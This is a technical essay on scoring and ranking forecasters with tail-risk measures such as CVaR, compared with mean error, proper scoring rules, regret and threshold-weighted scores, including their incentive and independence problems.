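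Acting on only one forecast is not a reason to prefer either mean absolute error or CVaR. The argument against using the mean is that it describes many forecasts, while someone who acts once gets a single error. Averages do matter more when errors accumulate. Over 1,000 independent forecasts, A's errors would add up to about 1,700 and B's to 2,000, and chance would rarely move A's total by more than 200. But even for a single forecast, A has the smaller error nineteen times out of twenty. CVaR is also an average over possible cases, and a single forecast has a 90% chance of falling outside the worst tenth. The choice depends on how much harm an error of 15 would do compared with the benefit of missing by 1 instead of 2.

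When errors share a cause, such as one storm that spoils the forecasts for twenty regions, they won't cancel out over the year. A user who bears the losses in every region can add them up and treat the storm as one case, whether they then summarize the cases by the mean or by conditional value at risk.

### Hard cases becoming more common

The average error of wind forecasts in calm years is a poor guide to their average error in stormy ones. By the reweighting formula, CVaR is the worst expected loss if hard cases become up to 1/(1 − α) times as common, which is ten times at the 90% level. A decision maker who doubts that the future will contain the same mix of cases as the record therefore has a reason to use CVaR, even without any special attitude to risk.

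The strength of the argument depends on what might change. Reweighting can make a recorded storm count ten times, but it can't add a hurricane to a record that has none, whatever the tail level. The factor of ten is also only a by-product of choosing the 90% level. A user who expects storms to become at most twice as common should use a factor of 2, which corresponds to the 50% level. At that level, A ranks second of the three forecasters instead of last.

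Löhr and colleagues raise a further problem for models that calculate CVaR from estimated probabilities. CVaR takes the worst case over a set of reweightings of the estimate. If the estimate is far enough off, the true distribution can lie outside that set, and the worst case gives no protection against it. They instead use a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that are plausible given the data. This set is large where the model has seen few similar cases. For each distribution in it, they calculate the expected loss above a threshold, and they choose the prediction whose highest result is lowest. The method has two settings, one for how far into the tail to look and one for how much to distrust the estimate.

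### Minimax and regret

At one extreme of those settings, the method becomes the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, which is to choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Minimax ignores how likely each outcome is, as long as it is possible. For a quantity that is either 0 or 10, the minimax forecast is 5, even if the chance of a 10 is one in a million. CVaR lies between the average and minimax. The forecast with the lowest CVaR at 90% is also 5 when the chance of a 10 is 10%, but it is 0 when that chance is 1%.

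CVaR shares a weakness with minimax when used to compare forecasters. One forecaster's worst case may be a different future from another's, although both will face the same future. For example, if a tenth of days are stormy, a tenth are very hot, and two forecasters are exact on all the others, one may make its worst errors on the stormy days and the other on the hot days.

| Forecaster | Miss on storm days | Miss on hot days | MAE | CVaR at 90% |
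|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |

P has the lower CVaR, but choosing it reduces the error by only 1 per day if storms become dominant and increases it by 9 per day if heat does.

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by their regret. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best option available in that future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, that is Q, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 9 for P. An advantage of regret is that it excludes any loss that no available option could have avoided. With two forecasters, it is also easy to calculate from a record, by subtracting one forecaster's loss from the other's in each case and taking the CVaR of the differences.

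A defect of minimax regret is that the choice between two forecasters can depend on a third. Suppose R is exact on storm days and misses by 20 on hot days. Adding R raises the regret of P and Q on storm days, so the largest regrets become 9 for P, 10 for Q and 20 for R. The rule switches from Q to P, even though R is the worst of the three by minimax regret, MAE and CVaR.

### What the coherence axioms settle

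Advocates of CVaR often point out that it is coherent, meaning that it satisfies the four axioms in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). For forecast losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one forecaster's loss is at least as large as another's in every case, so is its score.
- Translation invariance: adding 1 to every loss adds 1 to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the score.
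- Subadditivity: if someone bears two losses at once, the score of the total is no higher than the sum of the two scores.

CVaR has all four properties of coherence, but so do the plain average and the largest loss. RMSE lacks translation invariance, since adding 1 to each of A's misses raises its RMSE by only 0.58, from 3.49 to 4.07. Coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, which can violate subadditivity, but it doesn't help in choosing between CVaR and MAE, because both are coherent.

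Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, looked for axioms that single out CVaR. They had bank regulation in mind, where the international Basel rules were replacing VaR at 99% with CVaR at 97.5%. Three of their axioms are mild: monotonicity, dependence only on the distribution of losses, and "prudence", which means that scores calculated from better and better approximations must not converge to a value below the true score. The fourth, "no reward for concentration", does the most to single out CVaR. It requires that there be some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which the capital requirement for a pair of positions is the sum of their separate requirements whenever both suffer their largest losses in that event. Only CVaR, at some level, satisfies all four axioms.

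The fourth axiom makes sense for a regulator who doesn't want banks to claim the benefits of diversification for assets that will crash together, but it has no obvious counterpart in choosing between forecasters. It also wouldn't rule out the MAE, because the plain average is additive for any two losses. Prudence is the axiom that excludes the average for bank portfolios. The average can fail it because a portfolio can make unlimited gains as well as losses. Absolute errors are never below zero, so the average satisfies prudence for them, by Fatou's lemma.

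In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) call the fourth axiom "arguably quite strong" and replace it with a weaker aversion to concentration. They find that any measure with this aversion depends only on the CVaR and the average, which gives some support to looking at both.

*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) distinguishes the coherence axioms, which describe only what properties a number assigned to a loss should have, from the axioms of decision theory, which describe how someone should rank uncertain prospects. The main objection to CVaR comes from decision theory.

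### The independence objection

Expected utility theory holds that a decision maker should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's goals rationally, and lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. Someone who follows the theory doesn't need a separate average of the worst errors, because the loss assigned to each error should already reflect its harm. If an error of 15 does a hundred times the harm of an error of 1, they should assign losses of 100 and 1 and score forecasts by the plain average loss.

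The theory depends on an axiom called independence. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates this axiom with a driver who prefers route X to route Y. Suppose both routes lie beyond a bridge that may be closed, in which case the driver must take detour Z. The axiom requires that the driver still prefer "X if the bridge is open, otherwise Z" to "Y if the bridge is open, otherwise Z". The detour is the same in both plans, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them.

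CVaR breaks this axiom. Suppose forecaster X always errs by 3, while forecaster Y errs by 10 in 5% of cases and is exact in the rest. At the 90% level, X's CVaR is 3. Y's tail is half errors of 10 and half zeros, so its CVaR is 5 and X ranks higher. Suppose the number of questions then doubles, and both forecasters get all the new ones exactly right. X's errors of 3 still fill the tail, so its CVaR stays at 3. Y's errors of 10 are now only 2.5% of all cases, a quarter of the tail, so its CVaR falls to 2.5 and Y ranks higher.

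| Record | MAE of X | MAE of Y | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| With as many exact questions added | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |

The added questions contain no information about which forecaster is better, yet they reverse the CVaR ranking. The MAE and RMSE rankings don't change, because questions on which both forecasters have equal errors leave the differences between their total absolute errors and total squared errors unchanged.

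Adding the exact questions has the same effect as moving from the 90% level to the 80% level on the original ones. A tail level therefore means little without describing the questions it applies to. A contest organizer could change the winner by adding easy questions, without changing any forecasts.

The reversal can also make one person's choices inconsistent over time. A user who will face the enlarged set of questions chooses Y, because its score of 2.5 is lower than X's 3. Before each forecast, the user learns whether the question is one of the easy ones. If it is, the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the question comes from the original set, where X scores 3 and Y scores 5. The user therefore wants to abandon Y whenever the choice matters. The four coherence axioms allow contradictions of this kind between earlier and later judgements, but *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds an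 axiom that forbids them.

Two modifications seem to help but don't solve the problem. One is to average a fixed number of the worst errors instead of a fixed share. Adding questions that both forecasters predict exactly then changes nothing, but adding other shared questions can still reverse the ranking. Suppose one forecaster misses two questions by 6 and 6, and another misses them by 10 and 1. Their two worst errors add up to 12 and 11, so the second forecaster ranks better. If both also miss a third question by 6, the totals become 12 and 16, and the first ranks better.

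The other modification is to set a limit on CVaR and choose the forecaster with the lowest MAE among those within it. With a limit of 4, only X qualifies on the original questions. Both X and Y qualify on the enlarged set, and Y is chosen for its lower MAE. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) analyses investors who maximise their expected return subject to a limit on CVaR. They behave as if they were unsure of their own utility function and judged each choice by the function, from a family of possible ones, that gives it the lowest expected utility.

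### Giving up independence

Some theorists think the axiom is wrong. Many people violate it, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of choices. In a later version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair. The reversal between X and Y has the same structure, with X as the sure thing.

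Expected utility theory requires a preference between two prospects to hold when the probabilities of both are mixed with those of a third. Yaari's alternative to expected utility, in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), instead requires the preference to hold when the payments are mixed, which means averaging them quantile by quantile (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). CVaR meets this requirement. Averaging X's and Y's errors with zeros halves every error, so that X always errs by 1.5 and Y errs by 5 in 5% of cases. Their CVaRs fall to 1.5 and 2.5, so X still ranks ahead, whereas halving the frequency of the errors instead of their size reverses the ranking.

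In Yaari's theory people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. Kou and Peng give the distortion that corresponds to CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\int_0^\infty h\big(P(L>x)\big)\,dx,\qquad h(p)=\min\left(1,\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

for losses that are never negative. With $h(p)=p$, the same formula gives the plain average. At the 90% level, CVaR multiplies every probability by ten, up to a maximum of 1. A 5% chance of an error counts as 50%, and any chance of 10% or more counts as certainty. Adding the exact questions cuts X's chance of an error from 100% to 50%, which makes no difference because both count as certainty. It cuts Y's from 5% to 2.5%, which halves Y's score.

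According to Wang and Zitikis, every risk-averse preference in Yaari's theory corresponds to a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. CVaR therefore has a respectable place in decision theory, as the preference of someone who treats a 10% chance of an error as no better than a certainty of it. Few people would describe their own attitude that way. Allais-type choices show that people's preferences can depend on outcomes the options share, but they don't show that a comparison of forecasters should. The objection to this dependence matters less in practice to a user whose questions are fixed in advance and can't be padded, but it is a serious problem for public rankings, where somebody has to decide which questions to include.

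### Fixing the tolerance

There is a way to ignore small errors without violating independence, which is to choose a tolerance $c$ in advance and charge only for the excess over it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;|e|-c)\big].$$

A grid operator with 500 megawatts of spare capacity could set the tolerance $c$ at 500, so that a miss of 400 scores 0 and a miss of 700 scores 200. This score is a plain average of a loss, so it satisfies independence. With a tolerance of 5, X scores 0 on both the original and the enlarged set of questions, while Y scores 0.25 on the original set and 0.125 on the enlarged one. X therefore ranks ahead of Y on both sets, though the ranking reverses on both at any tolerance below about 2.6.

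CVaR contains the same kind of excess, but the threshold depends on each forecaster's own record. It is 3 for X and 0 for Y. Using the same threshold for every forecaster removes the dependence on easy questions.

The disadvantage of using a tolerance is that somebody has to know its value, in megawatts or degrees, and that value may not carry over from one series to another. A tail level of 90% can be applied to any series, but a user who can't say which errors are tolerable has also given no reason why only the worst tenth should matter.

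Tolerances can be combined as well. *Robust Optimization of Forecast Combinations* (2018) uses the fact that every symmetric convex loss is a weighted mixture of these excess losses. "Symmetric" means that misses in either direction cost the same. The MAE puts all the weight on a tolerance of zero, and squared error spreads it evenly over all tolerances:

$$e^2=2\int_0^\infty \max(0,\;|e|-c)\,dc.$$

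A decision maker whose harm starts to grow much faster when forecast errors pass 500 megawatts, and faster still when they pass 1,000, could put weight on both thresholds. The result would still be a single loss function to average.

### Comparing forecasters without an exact loss

A user who doesn't know the right tolerance can compare two forecasters at every tolerance. If one is better at all of them, that forecaster is also better at every tail level and under every symmetric convex loss, so the user can rank the two without deciding whether to use CVaR. Adding questions on which both have the same errors can't reverse this ranking, because the added questions raise both total excesses equally at each tolerance. The ranking of X and Y can reverse because neither is better at every tolerance.

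This is the appeal of comparing forecasters by stochastic dominance, as Jin and colleagues do. They take a benchmark forecaster and test whether any rival has a lower average excess at any threshold, on either side of zero. If no rival's is significantly lower, they conclude that the benchmark is superior and discard the rivals. That conclusion needs a long record, because in a short one a rival's advantage at high thresholds may depend on two or three errors, and the test can miss it.

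Dominance is also a demanding standard. *Robust Optimization of Forecast Combinations* argues that the losses Jin and colleagues allow include some that no user would have. If errors range from −1 to 1, one permitted loss is zero for any error above −0.999, so a forecaster can fail the test because of errors between −1 and −0.999 alone. The paper restricts the comparison to symmetric convex losses, which makes a clear winner more likely but may not suit users for whom errors in one direction are worse than equal errors in the other.

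It then uses dominance to build forecasts as well as to judge them. In its simplest example, the outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The first forecast is another such number, and the second is the average of two more. Their mean squared errors are 1/6 and 1/8. Giving the first a weight of one third and the second two thirds lowers the mean squared error to 1/9, and this combination beats every other combination of the two under every symmetric convex loss. In an application to daily changes in the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, combinations required to dominate a benchmark were more accurate on new data than simple averages or combinations optimised without that requirement.

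Corradi and colleagues applied their improved test to forecasts of US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey suits the test because it doesn't tell participants how their forecasts will be scored. For forecasts a year ahead, averages over small pools of recently accurate forecasters beat the average over the whole panel, and Corradi and colleagues conclude that they do so regardless of the loss function. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because it rejects the benchmark if some rival does better under at least one of the permitted losses, even if not under all of them.

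### Large errors that cost little

The harm done by a forecast error often depends more on what somebody did because of the forecast than on the size of the error. Every measure so far is based on size. Suppose that a harbour closes its flood gate whenever the forecast tide is 3 metres or more, and that the town floods if a tide of 3 metres or more arrives with the gate open. A forecast of 4.5 metres before a tide of 3.5 is wrong by a metre, but the gate is closed and the town stays dry. A forecast of 2.9 metres before a tide of 3.1 is wrong by 20 centimetres, but the gate is open and the town floods. A tail score would pick out the first error because it is larger, even though it did no harm.

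*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* makes a similar argument about finance. A small change in a forecast can trigger a large, expensive trade or push a portfolio to its trading limit. Two errors of the same size, in the same part of the tail, can then have very different costs, depending on whether the limit was binding that day. A score that only emphasises extreme outcomes can't distinguish between them, so the paper weights errors by how much they change the decision.

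The direction of an error matters for the same reason. If a power company underestimates demand, it may have to cut customers off, and if it overestimates demand, it pays for idle capacity. Suppose each unit of error costs 9 when the forecast is too low and 1 when it is too high. Two forecasters are each off by 10 a tenth of the time and exact otherwise, but one always misses low and the other always misses high. They have the same MAE, RMSE and CVaR, but the first costs an average of 9 per forecast and the second an average of 1.

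Diebold and Shin handle unequal costs by weighting overestimates and underestimates differently, which leads to the quantile loss. If underestimates cost the company 9 per unit and overestimates cost 1, the best forecast is the 90% quantile, so a forecaster who understands these costs will aim high on purpose. Scoring by absolute error then penalises the forecaster for doing the job well, and CVaR adds to the penalty whenever the deliberate overestimates are among the largest errors.

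Jin and colleagues' dominance test allows for lopsided costs, but it requires the loss to depend only on the forecast error, as Corradi and colleagues state. The flood gate does not meet this requirement, since an error of 20 centimetres is disastrous near 3 metres and harmless elsewhere. In such cases, forecasts should be scored by the cost of each decision they led to, and a user who has recorded those costs can average them directly.

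## What a tail score rewards forecasters for reporting

The comparisons so far treated the forecasts as fixed, but forecasters who know how they will be scored can change what they report. Even when nobody does this on purpose, a badly chosen score can favour a less accurate forecaster over a more accurate one.

### Propriety and consistency

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. If a forecaster believes the distribution $G$ and lower scores are better, this means

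$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\big[S(G,Y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\big[S(F,Y)\big]\quad\text{for every possible report }F.$$

The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $r$ expects a score of

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the same whatever the report. The term $(r-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at $r=p$.

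Consistency is the same idea for single-number forecasts. A scoring function is consistent for the mean if reporting the mean always gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting cites Leonard Savage's 1971 result that, apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only score based purely on the forecast error that is consistent for the mean. A user who needs means therefore can't, for example, cube the errors to give large ones more weight, because forecasters would then get better scores by reporting something else.

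### The best report under CVaR

A proper score remains proper when averaged over a record, but not when summarized by its CVaR. Suppose every question on a long list has a true probability of 0.3. A forecaster who always says 30% has a Brier loss of 0.49 on the 30% of questions where the event happens and 0.09 on the others, for a mean of 0.21. The worst 10% of these losses are all 0.49, so the CVaR at the 90% level is 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25 on every question, so the mean and the CVaR are both 0.25. CVaR ranks this forecaster first, although saying 50% to everything takes no knowledge.

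A short calculation gives the best report for any probability $p$ up to 1/2. If the report $r$ is also at most 1/2, the larger loss is $(1-r)^2$, which occurs when the event happens. When $p$ is below the tail share, these losses fill a fraction $q=p/(1-\alpha)$ of the tail, and losses of $r^2$ fill the rest:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2.$$

This is the expected Brier score for an event of probability $q$, so it is lowest at $r=q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the best report is 1/2, because beyond that point $r^2$ becomes the larger loss and the tail gets worse again. When $p$ is at or above the tail share, the tail contains only losses of $(1-r)^2$, and the best report is also 1/2. In every case, then,

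$$r^*=\min\left(\frac{p}{1-\alpha},\;\frac12\right).$$

| True probability | Best report for CVaR at 90% | Mean Brier, honest | Mean Brier, best report for CVaR | CVaR, honest | CVaR, best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.453 | 0.250 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.490 | 0.250 |

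By symmetry, the best report is 50% for every event with a probability between 5% and 95%. The logarithmic score leads to the same reports. In the reweighting formula, the hostile critic can make an event up to ten times as common, and the forecaster does best by reporting the probability that the critic will create. Anyone who reads the 20% reported for a 2% event as its probability will prepare for a risk ten times too high.

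On a record that mixes easy and hard questions, the hard ones affect the best reports for the easy ones. If the probability of the less likely answer averages at least 5% over the record, no set of reports has a lower CVaR at 90% than reporting 50% on every question. This is because the critic can reweight the cases until both answers are equally likely on every question that still counts, and any report on such a question has an average loss of at least 0.25. For example, if half the questions have a probability of 30% and half have 2%, the best report for the 2% events is 50%, whereas it would be 20% if every question had a probability of 2%.

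Combining the average and the CVaR in one score weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. With 90% of the weight on the mean Brier score and 10% on its CVaR, a forecaster scores best on a list of events that each have a 2% chance by reporting 3.8%.

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, studied the same trade-off by splitting a proper score into two parts. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and refinement error is the uncertainty that remains after calibration. They conclude that minimising CVaR reduces both errors in the tail at the expense of the other cases, and add that the averages over all cases "would only get better". The 0.3 example contradicts this last claim, because moving the forecast from 30% to 50% raises the average calibration error from 0 to 0.04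 and leaves the refinement error at 0.21.

In their simulation of a rare disease, training on CVaR reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.1% to 7.5% for patients with the disease and from 6.4% to 3.7% overall. Training can improve a badly calibrated model everywhere, but it can't improve the average calibration of a model that is already perfectly calibrated.

### Choosing the tail by the outcome

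CVaR selects cases by the size of the loss. People also commonly select cases by outcome, waiting for a crash or a storm and then asking who predicted it. For a 2% event scored only when it happens, the best report is 100%. For the same event, the best report is 20% under CVaR at 90% and 2% under the mean Brier score.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its name in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists' acquittal became final only in November 2015, with a ruling by Italy's Supreme Court.

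Their simulation shows how selecting cases by outcome can go wrong. Each of 10,000 outcomes is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.82 around a mean that varies from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster reports that mean, the "unconditional" forecaster always reports 0, and the "extremist" reports the mean plus 2.5. The table gives each forecaster's MAE on all cases and on the highest 5% of outcomes, and the CVaR derived from the distribution of the forecaster's errors.

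| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes | CVaR at 90%, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 2.06 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 3.93 |

The extremist scores best when only the cases with the highest outcomes are counted. CVaR avoids this problem because it also counts the extremist's false alarms, which are large errors. Scoring only the highest outcomes still misranks the forecasters when they give full distributions. The extremist's average CRPS (lower is better) is 2.05 on all cases, against 0.46 for the perfect forecaster, but on the highest outcomes it is 0.79 against 0.96.

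This is because multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for multiplying their believed distribution by the same weight. When only outcomes above a threshold count, they do best by giving all other outcomes no probability. For squared error, the best single-number forecast is the mean of the outcomes above the threshold, as *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and only values above 1.64 count, the best forecast is always 2.06.

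The popular absolute percentage error has a milder version of the same fault. It divides each error by the outcome, which gives low outcomes more weight, and Gneiting warns that it tends to favour forecasts that are far too low.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a model whose parameters and volatility change over time had a better (lower) average CRPS than a simpler model with fixed ones, 0.292 against 0.330. On the tenth or so of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the simpler model's advantage on those quarters was larger, 0.870 against 0.970. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models implausibly seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than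 one quarter ahead.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster wins even on the highest outcomes when most of the variation in outcomes comes from the mean, which the forecaster knows. Selecting cases by their forecasts rather than their outcomes is a legitimate way to check calibration. But some selections depend on the outcome less obviously. Cerqueira and colleagues' hard cases were the series on which repeating last year's value did worst, so they were series that had changed a lot. Methods that exaggerate change have an advantage on these series.

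### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold. In 2011 Gneiting and Ranjan proposed giving some thresholds more weight than others. Their score, the threshold-weighted CRPS, takes three steps:

1. Before seeing any outcomes, choose a weight $w(z)$ for every threshold $z$, such as 1 from 3 metres upwards and 0 below.
2. At each threshold, calculate the Brier score of the forecast probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be at most $z$.
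3. Multiply each Brier score by its weight and add up the results:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Each Brier score is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so the total is proper too. Suppose a tide has a 90% chance of reaching 2 metres and a 10% chance of reaching 5, and the weight is 1 from 3 metres upwards. A forecaster who reports those probabilities scores 0.02 if the tide is 2 metres and 1.62 if it is 5, for an expected score of 0.18. A forecaster who always reports 5 metres with certainty scores 2 if the tide is 2 metres and 0 if it is 5, for an expected score of 1.8. If only the 5-metre tides were scored, the second forecaster would do better, scoring 0 while the honest one scored 1.62.

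In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS with a threshold of 1.64 is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. These scores restore the correct order, but the perfect forecaster only narrowly beats the unconditional one. Because the weight is zero below the threshold, differences between forecasts there also have no effect on the score. A weight that rises gradually avoids this and widens the gap between the perfect and unconditional forecasters, which score 0.053 and 0.062.

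For single-number forecasts, Biegert and colleagues use a threshold-weighted squared error that Taggart proposed in 2022. The idea is to split the squared error into one part for the region below a threshold $t$ and one for the region above it. Writing $(z)_+$ for $\max(0,z)$, the part for high values is

$$s_t(x,y)=(y-t)_+^2-(x-t)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-t)_+,$$

where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome. With a threshold of 30 °C it works like this:

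| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 32 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 32 | 28 | 16 | 12 |

This score is consistent, but not strictly consistent, for the mean. If the mean is below 30, every forecast of 30 or less has the same expected score, so a forecaster who expects 25 can report 10 without worsening their expected score. The score penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which Biegert and colleagues say may encourage less extreme predictions. The choice between selecting by outcome and weighting by threshold can change which model scores best, as it did when they compared AI and physics-based weather models.

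Other tail-focused scores simplify the forecast distribution before scoring it. One method keeps only the tail and rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. This discards the tail's total probability, so forecasters who put it at 1% and 20% get the same score if their tails have the same shape. Another method, censoring, preserves that total by moving all the probability outside the tail to a single point. de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper within the region of interest when applied to the censored distribution, but not when applied to the rescaled tail. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) fixes the rescaled version by adding a separate score for the tail's total probability.

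*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies censoring to forecasts of whole paths over time, such as a data centre's electricity load over the coming day. Its score replaces unimportant paths with an average one, then measures the distance between the forecast paths and the real ones. In a test on exchange rates, a version tailored to investment decisions picked out the most useful forecasting model in 16 of 20 trials, while the CRPS never did. In a test on cloud-computing capacity, the tailored version and the ordinary quantile loss both picked out the most useful model in all 20 trials, but the quantile loss ranked the full set of models better.

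Threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly proper within a single tail, because a forecast has the same expected score above $r$ as the truth only if it matches the true probabilities at every threshold above $r$. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) proves the corresponding result for forecasts of when something will happen, scored up to a fixed date. Redhead and colleagues object that threshold-weighted scores generally lose strict propriety within the region of interest. Their objection applies to a region in the middle of the distribution, where the score also depends on how much probability lies below the region.

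### What proper scores miss in the far tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, under a proper score with any choice of weights, a forecast can get the tail badly wrong and still have an expected score as close as you like to the best possible. The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. However small λ is, the mixture has the heavier tail far enough out, but its expected score approaches the best possible as λ shrinks. For the CRPS, the penalty is λ² times the penalty for reporting the heavier-tailed distribution outright, or a millionth of it when λ is 0.1%.

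The theorem concerns features such as the largest possible value and how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and finds no benefit in using proper scores to assess such features. Brehmer and Strokorb consider high quantiles and CVaR less extreme and easier to score, so the theorem is less worrying for a user who cares about the worst 5% or 10%.

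Propriety also applies only to expected scores. If no outcome in a short record exceeds the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS gives a better score to whichever forecaster put less probability in the tail. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and found that, as they raised the threshold, their tests more often favoured the forecast whose tail was too light.

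### Why no score elicits CVaR alone

A bank that has to forecast the CVaR of its own losses faces a different problem, because no scoring function is strictly consistent for CVaR. Two investments illustrate this theorem, which is due to Gneiting. One always loses 5, and the other loses 10 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 5 at the 90% level, so if a strictly consistent score existed, 5 would be the best report for each.

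Now suppose a coin toss decides which investment the bank holds. The expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores for the two investments, so 5 would still be the best report. But the bank now loses 10 with probability 2.5% and 5 with probability 50%, so a quarter of the tail consists of losses of 10 and the rest of losses of 5. The CVaR is therefore 6.25, and the supposed score would wrongly reward a report of 5.

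Variance has the same defect, but a forecaster who states both the mean and the variance can be scored properly on the pair. Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that this also works for CVaR stated together with VaR, as Brehmer and Strokorb recount. Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula makes it possible to construct such a score. For positive losses $y$, a stated VaR of $v$ and a stated CVaR of $s$, one example is

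$$S(v,s,y)=\ln s+\frac1s\left[v+\frac{\max(0,\;y-v)}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The expected value of the bracket is lowest when $v$ is the VaR, by the minimisation formula, and that lowest value is the CVaR. The expected score is then $\ln s+\text{CVaR}/s$, which is lowest when $s$ is the CVaR.

Kou and Peng prefer the median of the tail, which they call median shortfall, to CVaR. At the 90% level it is the 95% quantile, so the ordinary quantile loss elicits it. But like any quantile, it can be unaffected by a very large error. Forecaster A's median shortfall is 1, despite the miss of 15.

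Anyone can still calculate the CVaR of a forecaster's past errors. Gneiting's theorem doesn't explain why the CVaR of Brier scores is improper, because VaR can be elicited and ranking forecasters by the VaR of their Brier scores fails in the same way. On the questions with a probability of 0.3, the honest forecaster's VaR at 90% is 0.49 and the other's is 0.25. Fissler and Ziegel's result doesn't help either, since it concerns how to score a stated VaR and CVaR, not how to summarise a record of losses.

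For past errors, the coin toss is another example of CVaR violating independence. An average loss always satisfies independence, so it cannot reproduce the CVaR ranking, whatever loss is used for individual forecasts.

### Reward by a proper score, audit by CVaR

The practical approach is to announce a proper score in advance, reward forecasters by its average over all cases, and use CVaR only to examine the record. A user with an unusual loss function can still base the score on it. Gneiting shows that the score is proper if the user asks for a full distribution, finds the single forecast or decision that minimizes the expected loss under that distribution, and scores the forecaster by the loss that results. A grid operator who can absorb misses of up to 500 megawatts could score forecasters this way and penalize them only for the excess.

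An auditor needs a benchmark for a forecaster's CVaR and can calculate one from the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster who says 2% on a long list of questions should have a 90% CVaR of 0.19, but it will be 0.58 if the events happen 6% of the time. This comparison can miss even large errors in the probabilities. A forecaster who always says 30% has a CVaR of 0.49 whether the events happen 30% or 60% of the time, because the worst 10% of losses are all 0.49 in both cases. An auditor should therefore also read the worst cases, look for a shared cause such as missing data or a wrong assumption, and compare the number of such cases with the number expected from the stated probabilities. If the auditor then cuts forecasters' pay for a high CVaR, the forecasters again have a reason to say 50%.

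## How many forecasts are needed to measure the tail

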